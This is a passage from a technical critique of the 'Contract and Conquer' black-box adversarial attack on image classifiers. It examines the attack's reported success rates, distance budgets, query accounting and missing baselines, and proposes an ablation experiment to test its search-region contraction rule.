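The ℓ2 distances on CIFAR-10 are about eight times as large for ViT-B as for ResNet-50, probably because ViT-B received the images enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels. An enlarged image has 49 times as many values, so the same change to every value gives an ℓ2 distance seven times as large.

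The success rates in this table are of little use for comparing the attacks, because the attacks did not share a limit on distance. HopSkipJump was not held to a budget of 0.25, since its mean ℓ∞ distance on ImageNet is 0.539. By the calculation used earlier for PAR, at most 61% of its examples can lie within 0.25 of the original. A common budget would therefore have made Contract and Conquer look better against most of the other attacks. GeoDA is the exception, because its mean distance is well below 0.25.

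### Results with scores

When T returned scores, the baselines were Square Attack and Sparse-RS, a random search that changes a small number of pixels by any amount.

| Dataset and target | Contract and Conquer: success | Square Attack: success | Sparse-RS: success | Contract and Conquer: mean ℓ∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 100% | 98% | 94% | 0.122 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B | 100% | 26% | 79% | 0.144 |
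| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 100% | 82% | 96% | 0.056 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B | 100% | 85% | 98% | 0.050 |

Square Attack's mean ℓ∞ distance was 0.250 in every setting because the attack deliberately moves pixel values to the edge of the budget. *RobustBlack* (2024), a study of attacks on defended models, also notes this behavior. Sparse-RS likewise has distances close to 1 by design. Neither attack tries to get closer to x after a success, so success rate is a fairer comparison than distance.

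The gap on ImageNet with ViT-B, 100% against 26%, is far too large to be due to chance. It also fits the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, who found that ViT-B/16 resists query-based attacks better than ResNet-50 and attributed this to its smoother decision boundary. Contract and Conquer did equally well on both targets, even though it had only about 200 queries left after labelling its training images.

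However, Square Attack seems to have performed unusually badly in these tests. In the original evaluation, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that it fooled an ImageNet ResNet-50 on every picture with δ = 0.05, after 73 queries on average. Ughi and colleagues found that it succeeded in 97% of targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 within 1,000 queries, also with δ = 0.05. Here it failed on 18% of CIFAR-10 pictures within 300 queries, even though the attacks were untargeted and the budget was five times as large. The discrepancy is large enough to suggest a problem with the settings, although the networks were different and newer training methods may have made them harder to fool. If the settings were at fault, the gap on ViT-B may be too large as well. Repeating the tests with δ = 0.05 would allow a direct comparison with the earlier figures.

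A budget of 0.25 is also large. It allows each value to move by about 64 colour steps, and Contract and Conquer's mean distance of 0.153 is about 39 steps. Many of these changes would be easy to see. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the attack performs under the small budgets that most studies use, where adversarial examples are rarer and excluding some of them matters more.

### What the query counts measure

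Contract and Conquer keeps looking for a closer adversarial example after its first success, and its query count includes those later queries. If its first batch of ten candidates fools T, the attacker has an adversarial example after 310 queries, but the recorded count can still be 490. This probably happened often. In the six settings with a limit of 500, the average counts are all between 487 and 490, so nearly every run must have continued almost to the limit.

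Square Attack's average is exactly 500 queries on ImageNet with ResNet-50, although it succeeded on 98% of the images. The original attack stops at its first success, so 500 can't be its usual query count. PAR's figure of 322 reflects stopping early, but it includes all queries up to the end of PAR's refinement, not just those up to the first misclassified input.

The initial labels take 299 queries per image, which is most of a 500-query limit. An attacker with many images could use fewer by sharing labels between them. For 100 images, labelling the whole pool of 10,000 photographs once would take an average of 100 queries per image. The published comparison doesn't share labels between images.

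The comparison also slightly favors the competing methods, because they could finish the round in which they passed the query limit. GeoDA, for example, averaged 604 queries on CIFAR-10 with ViT-B, about a fifth over the limit.

The slides also give running times, which query counts leave out. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, Contract and Conquer took 17.3 seconds per image, the ℓ2 version of HopSkipJump 6.3, Sign-OPT 12.7 and GeoDA 20.1. On ViT-B, PAR took 6.9 seconds and Contract and Conquer 17.9. Training a surrogate therefore makes the attack slower than the fastest rivals but not unusually slow. The training probably stops long before the hundredth pass in most rounds, because twenty rounds of 100 passes over 300 images would mean processing 600,000 images in 17.3 seconds.

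### Settings that don't match the results

Several published settings conflict with the results or with each other.

| Setting | Published value | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Contract and Conquer's budget δ | 0.125 in March 2026, 0.250 in the slides | Mean distances of 0.153 and 0.165 rule out 0.125 |
| Square Attack's budget | 32/255, or about 0.125 | Its distance is 0.250 on every image |
| Query limit for ViT-B on CIFAR-10 | 500 in March, 300 in the slides | An average of 490 rules out 300 |
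| Initial labelled inputs | 300 | The average for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 is 291 in total |
| Sparse-RS's limit on changed pixels | 2,000 | A CIFAR-10 picture has 1,024 pixels |

The first two conflicts probably have the same cause. If Chistyakova and Pautov ran both attacks with a budget of 0.25 and listed an older value, the comparison of success rates is still fair. The number of initial labels in the CIFAR-10 runs against ResNet-50 is more important because it determines how many rounds the attack could run, and nobody can reproduce those results without it.

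The results for combined attacks are also odd. On ImageNet with ViT-B, PAR alone reached a mean ℓ2 distance of 38.8. The mean was 51.5 when Sign-OPT continued from PAR's result and 56.5 when HopSkipJump did. An attacker who keeps the closest example so far can't end up with a more distant one by searching longer. Either PAR had fewer queries in the combined attacks, or the later stage discarded the closest example. The same pattern appears on CIFAR-10.

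### Rivals that the comparison leaves out

HopSkipJump was a weak baseline for a 500-query limit. It used 100 samples for its first direction estimate, and the sample count grows with the square root of the iteration number, so the first three estimates take 414 queries and a fourth would exceed the limit.

Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2021) designed SurFree, a label-only attack, for this range. It picks random directions and looks for closer misclassified points along an arc from the current boundary point towards x, without using queries to estimate a gradient. They compared it with three other attacks on 350 ImageNet pictures, with a ResNet-18 as the target, and gave every attack the same first adversarial example. The table shows how often each attack got within a given ℓ2 distance of the original after 500 queries.

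| Attack | Within 30 | Within 10 | Within 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SurFree | 90% | 44% | 23% |
| QEBA | 71% | 32% | 17% |
| GeoDA | 79% | 25% | 14% |
| HopSkipJump | 56% | 13% | 7% |

SurFree's mean distance on ResNet-18 was 17.4 after 100 queries and 10.2 after 1,000. Contract and Conquer's was 35.1 on ResNet-50 with a limit of 500 queries. This doesn't prove that SurFree is better, because the ResNet-18 was a weaker classifier, with 70% accuracy against the ResNet-50's 80%. Given these results, though, SurFree is an obvious rival to test, and Chistyakova and Pautov omitted it.

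None of the rivals had a surrogate, either. In their 2023 survey, Suya and colleagues warned against comparing attacks that have different resources. When they gave surrogates to an attack that had lost such a comparison, the reported ranking no longer held. When the target model returns scores, suitable rivals already exist. Zheng and colleagues found that MCG, PRGF and other score-based attacks that use surrogates needed fewer queries and smaller perturbations than attacks without them.

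The published settings for Contract and Conquer give the surrogate's architecture, ResNet-18, but not its starting weights. The slides mention "fine-tuning a surrogate model," which may mean the surrogate was pretrained. If it had already been trained to classify ImageNet, its adversarial examples might often fool T without any distillation. A simple control would be to attack the surrogate before distillation, with the same budget, and test the resulting examples on T.

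### Why the results hardly test contraction

The slides attribute the small distances to "search space contraction". The experiments can't support this, because they never vary the contraction factor or switch contraction off.

With t = 0.99, there was also little contraction to measure. Even if all of the roughly 20 rounds on ImageNet fail, the rule shrinks the radius by only 18%. Short moves can reduce it further, but the published results don't include the radii. Each restart resets the radius, so an attack with several successes has even fewer rounds to shrink it.

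The small distances more likely come from lowering δ after each success. A restart forces later candidates closer to x, whereas contraction only keeps them near the last failure. If "search space contraction" includes these restarts, the slides may be right, but then the small distances come from a step that the convergence guarantee doesn't involve.

The surrogate clearly contributes to the attack's performance. When T returned scores instead of labels, Contract and Conquer's mean ℓ∞ distance fell by 20% on ImageNet with ResNet-50 and by 29% on CIFAR-10 with ViT-B. The contraction rule stayed the same, so the improvement probably came from a surrogate that matched T more closely.

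Distillation may explain most of the success rate. In the 2024 attack by Lukyanov and colleagues, which never shrinks its region, 66% of candidates on CIFAR-10 fooled T after the first round of training. If Contract and Conquer's first candidates fool T at a similar rate, at least one in a batch of ten will usually succeed before the region contracts.

### What earlier work found about tuning surrogates

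*Hybrid Batch Attacks* (Suya, Chi and colleagues, 2019) tested whether retraining a surrogate on the answers from T helps, separately from the surrogate's other benefits, and found mixed results.

They combined surrogates with two score-based attacks that estimate gradients, AutoZOOM and NES. The attacker first runs a white-box attack on a group of surrogates and tries the result on T. If it fails, the gradient-estimating attack starts from that failed candidate instead of from x, but still searches the whole ball around x. In another version, the attacker also retrains the surrogates on inputs that T labelled during earlier attacks. The table gives the average number of queries per adversarial example for targeted attacks on normally trained networks.

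| Dataset | Attack | Start from x | Start from the surrogates' candidate | Same, with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | AutoZOOM | 1,610 | 282 | 194 |
| MNIST | NES | 3,284 | 1,000 | 671 |
| CIFAR-10 | AutoZOOM | 1,203 | 276 | 459 |
| CIFAR-10 | NES | 1,091 | 340 | 427 |
| ImageNet | AutoZOOM | 44,354 | 30,089 | not tested |
| ImageNet | NES | 18,797 | 14,430 | not tested |

Starting the attack from the surrogates' candidate reduced the number of queries in every row. Retraining the surrogates saved about a third more on MNIST but made the attack worse on CIFAR-10, where the share of their adversarial examples that fooled T fell from 65.6% to 19.7% with AutoZOOM. Suya and colleagues suspect that inputs from an attack are too similar to one another to make good training data, though they say they don't fully understand the failure.

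This doesn't mean that retraining harms Contract and Conquer. The 2019 surrogates had to work on new images, while Contract and Conquer trains a surrogate for a single image and needs it to be accurate only near that image. The 2024 attack, which retraining helped modestly, is more similar to Contract and Conquer. But retraining may help on one dataset and not on another, so it needs to be tested on each.

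The 2019 study also offers some support for searching near a failed candidate. Part of the saving came from candidates that fooled T immediately, after one query. When Suya and colleagues excluded those, AutoZOOM still needed only 781 queries per success on CIFAR-10, compared with 2,143 when it started from x. Failed candidates were therefore good starting points. This supports Contract and Conquer's choice of centre for its search region, but not its shrinking radius, because the 2019 attack could still search anywhere in the ball.

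Surrogates helped much less when they were less similar to the target. Against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, candidates from normally trained surrogates reduced NES's queries by only 0.7%, while candidates from adversarially trained surrogates reduced them by 32.1%. Contract and Conquer has no published results against adversarially trained targets, where its surrogate might be less effective.

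### An experiment that would isolate the shrinking rule

There appears to be no independent replication of Contract and Conquer so far. A replication could also settle what contraction contributes, by running six versions of the attack that differ only in the search region:

- One version searches the whole ball around x in every round.
- One uses the contraction rule with t = 1.
- Four use the rule with t = 0.99, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5.

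Even when t is 1, the next candidate still has to lie within the last distance moved, so after a move of 0.01 no later move can be longer than 0.01. But the moves can add up to any total, so no input in the ball becomes permanently unreachable. Comparing the first two versions would show the effect of tying the radius to the last move. Comparing t = 1 with the lower factors would show the effect of shrinking the radius further.

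All six versions should share the same initial labels, starting weights and random starts. They would then behave identically until the first batch fails, and any later difference would come from the search region. The versions can't differ on images where the first batch succeeds, so the budget should be small enough that the first batch often fails. A budget of 0.05 on ImageNet would also make the results comparable with earlier work.

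Each run should stop at its first success and record the number of queries, with and without the initial labels. Andriushchenko and colleagues provide a good model: they report average and median queries alongside the failure rate, and plot how the success rate rises over the first 200 queries. A second test could examine how close the attack gets to x. Maho and colleagues do this by plotting the smallest distance found so far against the number of queries, which shows each attack's progress at every possible query limit.

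The test images should have known adversarial examples. The researchers have the target's weights, so they can find an example within δ by a white-box attack on T and hide it from the black-box attacker. A failed run then means that the attack missed an adversarial example in the ball. After each failed round, the researchers can check whether the known example is still in the reachable set. T may have other adversarial examples nearby, so a run that excludes the known one could still succeed. But if such runs fail much more often than whole-ball runs on the same images, contraction is the likely cause.

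A seventh version could search the whole ball from new random starts without retraining the first surrogate. Its success rate would show how much the initial distillation achieves alone.

A hundred images would be too few to distinguish a 90% success rate from 95%, which takes about 430 images per version if each version has its own sample. Using the same images for every version would reduce that number, because images differ greatly in difficulty. In the 2019 tests on ImageNet, the easiest tenth of the images on which the first candidate failed took an average of 1,522 queries with NES, compared with 14,828 for the whole set. At 17.3 seconds per image, running the six main versions on 1,000 images would take about 29 hours on hardware like that used in the original tests.
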